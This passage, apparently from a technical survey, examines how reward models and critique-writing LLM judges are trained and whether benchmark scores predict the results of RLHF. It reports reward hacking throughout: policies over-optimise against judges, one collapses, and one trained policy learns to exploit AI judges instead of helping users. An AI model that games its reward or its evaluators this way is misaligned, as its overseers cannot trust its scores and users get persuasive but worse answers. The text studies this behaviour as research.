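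If none of the eight critiques for a hard pair is acceptable, the strict rule gives them all a reward of 0, so the judge can't learn from the verdicts it got right. With a bonus, it still would. When all eight verdicts on an easy pair are right, the judge can learn to prefer the better critiques under either rule, but it learns nothing from a verdict-only reward.

### Better critiques

Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3, once with a verdict-only reward and once with R-Align, using the same data and settings. The table shows accuracy and spurious correctness (the share of right verdicts whose critique misses the deciding reason) on HelpSteer3.

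| Training | Accuracy, 8B | Spurious, 8B | Accuracy, 14B | Spurious, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 45.8% | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Verdict-only training made the larger judge slightly more accurate but its critiques worse. It had little effect on the smaller judge on HelpSteer3, so it does not always make critiques worse. R-Align lowered spurious correctness for both judges.

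Rationale Consistency, the share of human reasons that a judge finds, shows the same pattern. It fell from 0.25 to 0.21 after verdict-only training and rose to 0.37 when the reward also covered the reasons. Wang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 to label faults in the judges' reasons. Before training, 18% of the reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Verdict-only training raised this share to 62%, and the combined reward cut it to below 0.1%. The verdict-only judge apparently stopped looking for evidence because general praise earned the same reward.

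### Better verdicts?

R-Align improved verdicts much less than it improved critiques. Over verdict-only training, it raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's score by 0.8 points on HelpSteer3 and 3.9 on RewardBench 2, with no gain on PPE-Preference. The smaller judge's scores under the two kinds of training differed by less than a point on all three benchmarks.

The Rationale Consistency reward led to larger gains than the other reward under the same training pipeline, especially on JudgeBench. This benchmark tests knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and its labels are based on correctness rather than human preference.

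| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

According to the paper's text, both JudgeBench gains exceed seven points, but its scores imply gains of 9.1 and 6.3. The larger judge's best result was in code, where its score rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. JudgeBench has only 42 code pairs, so that rise amounts to eight more correct pairs. The smaller judge improved in all four subjects, so its overall gain is less likely to be luck.

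RM-NLHF's critique bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's score on all seven benchmarks. The paper reports that the average rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores with the bonus average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2.

Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with several other methods on seven benchmarks, including HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and two writing tests. The researchers had 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with human critiques. The table gives average scores.

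| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Verdict-only reinforcement learning | 60,000 | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Rationale Consistency reward | 12,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH beat every other method in the table on all seven benchmarks with both models. It outscored verdict-only training by about three points on average.

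The two rival critique rewards did no better here than verdict-only training, to within a few tenths of a point. This is weaker evidence against the Rationale Consistency reward, which needs human reasons and so could use only a fifth of the pairs. RM-NLHF could use all 60,000 pairs but still didn't show the advantage reported in its own paper. Li and colleagues ran both versions themselves, with smaller training runs and different starting models, and may not have found the best settings for these methods.

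### Learning a new form

A judge rewarded for matching reference critiques might learn their typical content instead of learning to judge. It would then still rely on surface features, just different ones. Some of the results fit this explanation.

On PPE-Preference, R-Align's 14-billion-parameter judge was as accurate as one trained only on verdicts (65.7%), but its spurious correctness was lower (26.9% compared with 45.7%). This may only show that the judge had learned which reasons Gemini 3 Pro tends to give, because that model wrote the references for this benchmark and for most of the training data, with only the label as a guide. The improvement on HelpSteer3 is harder to explain this way, because the references there summarise experts' comments.

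The Rationale Consistency judge's training also transferred poorly to creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons. Its consistency there was 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the untrained model. Rewarding the critique did prevent a loss, since verdict-only training lowered the figure to 0.17. The near-disappearance of one-sided praise could also be partly a matter of form. GPT-5 had turned the experts' comments into lists of specific faults, so a judge rewarded for matching them would learn to write specific faults.

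The JudgeBench results are the best evidence against the objection. A judge can't find the error in a logic puzzle by imitating the style of HelpSteer3's experts. If imitating style were enough, supervised fine-tuning on the experts' critiques should also have helped, but it lowered Qwen3-4B's average by 1.5 points.

Li and colleagues also tested whether other models could act on the critiques. Two language models revised answers to mathematics, coding and open-ended questions, using critiques from judges trained in different ways. Both models' answers improved most with EnGRICH's critiques, which suggests those critiques contained more useful information. But each judge had chosen which two of eight answers to revise, so better choices may explain part of the improvement.

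#### Rewarding the critique alone

When Wang and colleagues removed the verdict from the Rationale Consistency reward, the judge's verdicts began to contradict its reasons. It had learned to write the reasons people give as a skill separate from reaching a verdict. Including the verdict in the reward fixes the contradiction, but doesn't guarantee that the verdict is based on the written reasons.

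RM-NLHF ran a milder version of this test by giving the bonus for good critiques even when the verdict was wrong. The average over seven benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the critiques stopped improving later in training.

None of the four studies trained a judge on references that sound like expert feedback but cover only minor differences. If such a judge did as well on JudgeBench, the gains would come from writing detailed, specific critiques rather than from finding the deciding reason.

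### Pairs without human critiques

Asking a strong model whether a critique is sound would be the simplest way to avoid needing references, but it worked badly in RM-NLHF's small test on 49 hand-labelled critiques. GPT-5 mini, which scores similarity during RM-NLHF's training, also did poorly on its own, matching 24 of the labels, about what chance would give. It matched 42 when given a human critique for comparison.

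RM-NLHF instead trains a model called MetaRM to predict the reward. MetaRM learns from pairs with human critiques, then scores the judge's critiques of other pairs. About 36,000 of the 164,000 pairs in the full training set had human critiques. A fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate as the judge's critiques change during training, so the researchers keep updating it.

They compared three ways to reward judgements of the pairs that lacked human critiques. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

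| Reward on pairs without human critiques | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict and fixed MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict and updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |

The critique reward transfers to new pairs, with a gain of about two points, but MetaRM can't reliably replace the verdict check. When the researchers used only MetaRM's predictions on these pairs, Qwen-7B's average rose slightly to 55.8%, but Llama-8B's fell to 61.4%, and its RewardBench 2 score dropped from 52.0% to 35.6%.

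EnGRICH uses the human critiques to train the model that writes the key points. With Gemma 3 12B, freezing the key-point model after training it on the 12,000 human critiques gave an average of 66.7%, below the 67.4% from verdict-only training. The full method, which keeps training the key-point model alongside the judge, averaged 70.3%.

The extra training relies partly on preference labels. On pairs without human critiques, the key-point writer gets a higher reward when judgements with correct verdicts score higher against its points than judgements with incorrect ones. It therefore learns which points predict the label. These will often be the real reasons for the preference, but if longer answers usually win, the writer would also be rewarded for a point like "answer A is more detailed".

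In both studies, rewarding critiques on only some of the pairs did not beat verdict-only rewards. It did worse in an early RM-NLHF experiment. In EnGRICH, restricting the critique reward and the guided attempts to the 12,000 pairs with human critiques gave 67.4%, the same as verdict-only training.

### Rewarding agreement instead

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reward from the judge's own outputs, without reference critiques or labels. The judge writes eight judgements of each pair, and their average verdict is combined with its verdicts from earlier rounds to form a label. Each judgement gets +1 if it agrees with this label and −1 if it disagrees. Among those that agree, the critiques most similar in meaning to the others get an extra 0.1.

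Averaged over five benchmarks, the method did better than reinforcement learning on human labels.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| ConsistRM without the critique bonus | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| ConsistRM | 71.0% | 73.5% |

The critique bonus added 0.7 points for the smaller judge and 1.3 for the larger. Liang and colleagues report that the smaller judge's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 52.0% to 56.1% with the bonus. Accuracy fell when the least similar critiques also received the bonus. Agreement between critiques therefore seems a useful sign of quality on average, probably because sound critiques of a pair tend to mention the same fault while unsound ones vary.

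The method fails when the judge repeats the same mistake. Suppose six of eight judgements prefer the friendly passage that dates the Moon landing to 1968, and all six praise its helpful context. The passage becomes the preferred answer, so the six earn +1, or +1.1 if their critiques are especially alike, and the two that noticed the wrong year earn −1. Past verdicts then make the error hard to undo. If the judge's earlier labels all favoured the passage, eight correct verdicts in the next round would produce only a tie, and none would earn a reward. Errors like this can become more entrenched while average scores rise.

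Liang and colleagues also used human labels to prepare ConsistRM's training data. They started from HelpSteer3 and used its labels to remove the pairs that the untrained judge got right in all eight attempts. A developer without labels couldn't do this, and would have to train on the easy pairs too or identify them another way.

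## Do benchmark scores predict what happens when the reward model is used in training?

Benchmark scores only loosely predict the results of training. They identify very poor reward models, and they can predict fairly well how a reward model will choose among a few answers. Among good reward models, a higher score often doesn't lead to a better policy. In one experiment, two judges had almost the same accuracy, but the policy trained with one improved and the policy trained with the other collapsed.

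### Why training is a harder test

A benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training learns to produce whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. An error too rare to change a benchmark score much can therefore dominate training.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it above every answer without the phrase. A benchmark of 1,000 pairs would contain about two such answers, so the flaw could lower accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points at most. Best-of-16 sampling would select such an answer for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 sampling would do so for 63%.

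Reinforcement learning goes further because it makes the phrase more common. Developers often add a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the starting policy. If training fully optimised the score minus this penalty, the result would be

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

With β = 0.25, a two-point lead multiplies an answer's relative probability by e⁸ ≈ 2,981. The odds of the phrase appearing rise from 1 to 999 to 2,981 to 999, so about 75% of answers would contain it. Real training usually stops well short of this point, but it also makes the phrase more common.

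Reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's scores keep rising while the real quality of the answers stalls or falls. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers routinely measured accuracy on fixed preference pairs without knowing whether this predicts performance after training.

### Human votes on trained policies

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the first benchmark whose makers checked it against human opinions of trained policies. It contains 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can mark right or wrong.

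The researchers had nine reward models score the same answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each reward model, they built preference pairs from its scores and trained a copy of Llama on those pairs with DPO. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies, without knowing which was which.

The starting policy was rated 1178. Five of the nine reward models produced policies rated between 1189 and 1216. The other four produced policies rated between 1172 and 1176, no better than the starting policy. One of those four was Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which later won the competition based on disagreements between reward models.

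Accuracy on the human preferences was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 figure is probably too high, because the researchers compared many measures and this one did best. The benchmark's preferences, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena.

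DPO makes this a fairly mild test because the policy learns from a fixed set of labelled answers, so the reward model never scores the new kinds of answer the policy starts to write. Frick and colleagues did see signs of over-optimisation when they used the reward models to choose among up to 32 answers. On programming problems, many of them chose worse answers as the number of options grew.

### When the best scorers train the worst policies

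*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, mostly from real users, and compares reward models' scores on it with their performance in two uses. One is best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks the answer it scores highest out of 16. The paper tested 113 reward models on answers by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had not yet been through preference training. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

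That correlation depends partly on using a weak policy. Stronger policies got most of their 16 answers right, so it mattered less which answer the reward model picked, and results on different tasks were no longer correlated.

The researchers used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same Tulu model separately with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by their training data and by their lineage, the family of models they were built on.

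| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu lineage, prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu lineage, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

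In the first row, benchmark scores span almost 19 points, while results after training span about one point. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Across all 17 models, benchmark score and policy result correlate at 0.72, but the correlation is −0.72 without the three models trained on reversed labels. RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench show a similar pattern.

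The Llama reward models were also the best at choosing among the starting policy's answers, so they could evidently judge those answers. The problem probably began when training moved the policy away from producing such answers. Training for too long can't be the whole explanation, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run. The gap also remained when they changed the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

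They therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model from the same lineage as their policy, instead of using the high-scoring model itself. Three Llama-based models are weak evidence for a general rule about lineage, but they show that a reward model that is good at selecting answers can still be a poor choice for training.

### Equal scores, different skills

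A single benchmark score can also hide differences between reward models that matter when they are used. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained reward models for images without human preferences. They changed one detail in captions from the web, so that "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". A small scoring layer on top of a fixed vision-language model learned to score the original caption above the altered one.

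Two such layers were trained on different parts of the same data, one on the edits that CLIP (a model that measures how well a text fits an image) detected most easily and the other on those it detected least easily. The results are accuracies on pairs.

| Test | One layer | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
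| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

The two models score almost the same on Multimodal RewardBench, but one is 6.4 points better at judging hallucinations and the other is 6.6 points better at judging reasoning. A developer who used their Multimodal RewardBench scores to choose between them would be choosing at random, even though the models have different strengths.

Li and colleagues then used several reward models for best-of-16 sampling. Benchmark accuracy didn't predict which ones helped, and the gains depended more on the policy's answers. On two sets of questions where the policy's most common answer was usually right, majority voting beat the reward model. On harder questions, where the majority answer was wrong for 32% of prompts, a reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter model beat majority voting by 10.8 points. One built on an 8-billion-parameter model beat it by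 only 7.2 points, despite doing better on the benchmarks.

#### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

The researchers also retrained the scoring layer on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers, which automatic checks had marked as right or wrong. Choosing captions with the new layer reduced hallucination by 5.1 points on CHAIR, a measure of how often captions mention objects that aren't in the picture. But the new layer was only 61.5% accurate on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two layers trained on edited captions. It had specialised in this policy's mistakes, which differ from those the benchmark tests.

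This improved the choice of answers without changing the policy that generated them. When Li and colleagues trained the policy itself with DPO, the reward labels contributed little. The CHAIR rate fell from 44.6% to 41.4% with automatically checked pairs and to 41.2% with random pairs. CHAIR also supplied the labels for the retrained layer's caption pairs, so the 5.1-point gain partly reflects training on the same measure used for evaluation.

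A similar experiment used an object detector to check generated images. On 160 difficult prompts, images selected using the retrained layer passed 5.4 percentage points more often than randomly selected ones. Li and colleagues recommend that developers test how well a reward model picks the best of their own policy's answers.

### A collapse that accuracy did not predict

When a judge writes critiques, the quality of its reasons may also predict how well it works in training. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly identical accuracy but very different rates of spurious correctness (right verdicts with critiques that miss the deciding reason).

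| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, as pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% |
| Spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Policy after training | Collapsed | Improved from 53.9 to 59.1 |

Each judge was used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer that another model wrote in advance. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. An answer much longer than the reference also earned −1, so that the policy couldn't earn +1 through length alone.

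The rewards rose steadily with both judges, but the policy's average score on tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and conversation rose only with Qwen3-14B. With RRM-32B it fell sharply, which is the classic sign of over-optimisation, and a developer could not have detected this from the rewards alone.

Lai and colleagues conclude that spurious correctness drives this kind of failure. This is plausible because a judge that rewards bullet points for being easy to scan will train the policy to write them. But the two judges also differ in size and training, so a single comparison can't establish the cause.

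#### How much rests on one judge

To test this more widely, the researchers correlated each judge's benchmark results with the average score of the policy trained with it. The fidelity score, which counts a verdict only if the verdict and its critique are both right, predicted policy scores far better than accuracy did. But the correlations are based on only about seven judges, and RRM-32B is an extreme case. The table shows the correlations recalculated for the six judges whose policy scores the paper lists, which excludes RRM-32B.

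| Benchmark | Accuracy, as reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, as reported | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better than accuracy on all three benchmarks, but accuracy no longer looks like a poor predictor. Most of the reported gap between them comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The gap still matters because developers want to foresee a rare collapse, but showing that fidelity reliably predicts one would take several more judges like RRM-32B.

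#### Policies trained with better critics

The six judges also allow a more controlled comparison, because they include Qwen3 judges trained either with a verdict-only reward or with R-Align, which rewards a right verdict only if the critique is sound. The table averages the policies' scores on four maths, science and code tests, which have checkable answers, and on three conversation tests scored by AI judges. The last column also includes a test of instruction following.

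| Judge that trained the policy | Maths, science and code | Conversation | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 64.2 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 62.8 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict-only | 59.5 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 62.5 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 62.6 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict-only | 61.9 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 63.4 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

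Verdict-only training did little to make judges more useful for training policies. It raised the smaller judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with that judge was slightly worse overall than one trained with the original Qwen3-8B. Judges of both sizes produced better policies when trained with R-Align. The smaller judge was almost exactly as accurate with R-Align as with verdict-only training, so accuracy would not have predicted R-Align's two-point advantage in policy training.

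Training with any of the judges made the policy somewhat worse at maths, science and code, and nearly all the improvement was in conversation. Policies trained with R-Align's judges declined less on these checkable tests than those trained with verdict-only judges. This is good evidence for R-Align because no AI judge scored the test answers.

### Pairwise tests and pointwise use

Hu, He and colleagues (2026) suspect in *CE-RM* that the evaluation format is another reason for the gap. Most preference benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of two answers, but GRPO needs a score for every answer in a group. With eight answers, a pointwise judge makes eight assessments, while a pairwise judge needs 28 comparisons to cover every pair, or 56 to cover each pair in both orders. Lai and colleagues avoided the extra comparisons by judging each answer against one fixed reference.

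A pointwise judge that writes new criteria for each answer may judge one answer more strictly than another. CE-RM-4B therefore writes criteria from the question alone and applies them to every answer. In a preliminary test with a larger model, fixed criteria barely improved accuracy on RewardBench, which has two answers per prompt (0.3 points), but helped more on RewardBench 2, which mostly has four (1.0 points), and on RM-Bench, which has six (1.5 points).

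Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using groups of four answers. Arena-Hard uses a strong language model to compare a policy's answers with a baseline's.

| Reward model | Average of five benchmarks | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.5 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 56.5% | 75.0 | 27.1 |
| CE-RM-4B | 77.4% | 75.7 | 42.9 |
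| CE-RM-4B, average of four scores | 80.2% | 78.3 | 48.0 |

The benchmarks rank these reward models in the same order as the policy results, but the gaps differ in size. A 21-point lead on the benchmarks corresponded to a lead of less than one point on Arena-Hard, well within the margin of error, and almost 16 points in creative writing. Averaging four scores added only 2.8 points on the benchmarks but improved both policy results.

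Hu and colleagues trained policies only with pointwise judges, so this doesn't test the suspicion about pairwise judges. The experiments do show that a good pointwise judge can work well in training, even when it is much smaller than the judge it was compared with.

### When the test after training can be fooled

Comparing benchmark scores with policy results assumes that the policy results are sound. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this assumption can fail. They treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores from 0 to 9 counted as correct. They used its labels to train smaller Qwen3 judges, used those judges to train policies, and then had the gold judge score the policies on 1,000 new prompts. Because the gold judge is the standard throughout, any gap between its scores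 and a smaller judge's is a sign of over-optimisation.

Some of the small judges learned to output only a score. Others learned to reason before scoring, first by imitating the gold judge's reasoning and then through reinforcement learning. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set, where 100 is perfect, and what happened to the policies.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the gold judge |
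|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| 14B, score only, given criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, reasons first, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, reasons first, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasons first, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | High scores |

Agreement on the fixed set barely predicted the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning succeeded despite lower agreement. Larger score-only judges generally delayed over-optimisation and raised the policies' peak scores, but didn't prevent the decline.

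The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, but only the one that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning produced policies that the gold judge scored highly. The later reinforcement learning mainly reduced unusable outputs, from 5–10% to under 1%. Judges that imitated reasoning averaging 43 tokens led to more over-optimisation than those that imitated reasoning of about 200 tokens, and both did worse than the judges that wrote almost 1,000 tokens.

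The policies' answers undermine the apparent advantage of training on synthetic critiques. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers by one of the high-scoring policies and found that it had learned to exploit the judges instead of helping the user. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, and rewriting its instructions didn't solve the problem. The small judges had probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that exploited a small judge could also get high scores from the gold judge.

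The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard v2's creative-writing section, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, although the policy was built on the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored even higher on the benchmark, again by exploiting the judge, so the problem is not specific to pointwise scores.

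This weakens any evidence that relies on AI judges to score the trained policies, including all of CE-RM's policy results and the conversation column for R-Align. There is no sign that those policies used the same tricks, and one would expect preference training to improve conversation. But a higher score from an AI judge could mean that an answer is better or only that it is more persuasive. Tests with checkable answers are less exposed to this problem, as are Frick and colleagues' human votes, though style can sway people too. A more convincing study would train policies online with many reward models, as Malik and colleagues did, and have people judge the answers.
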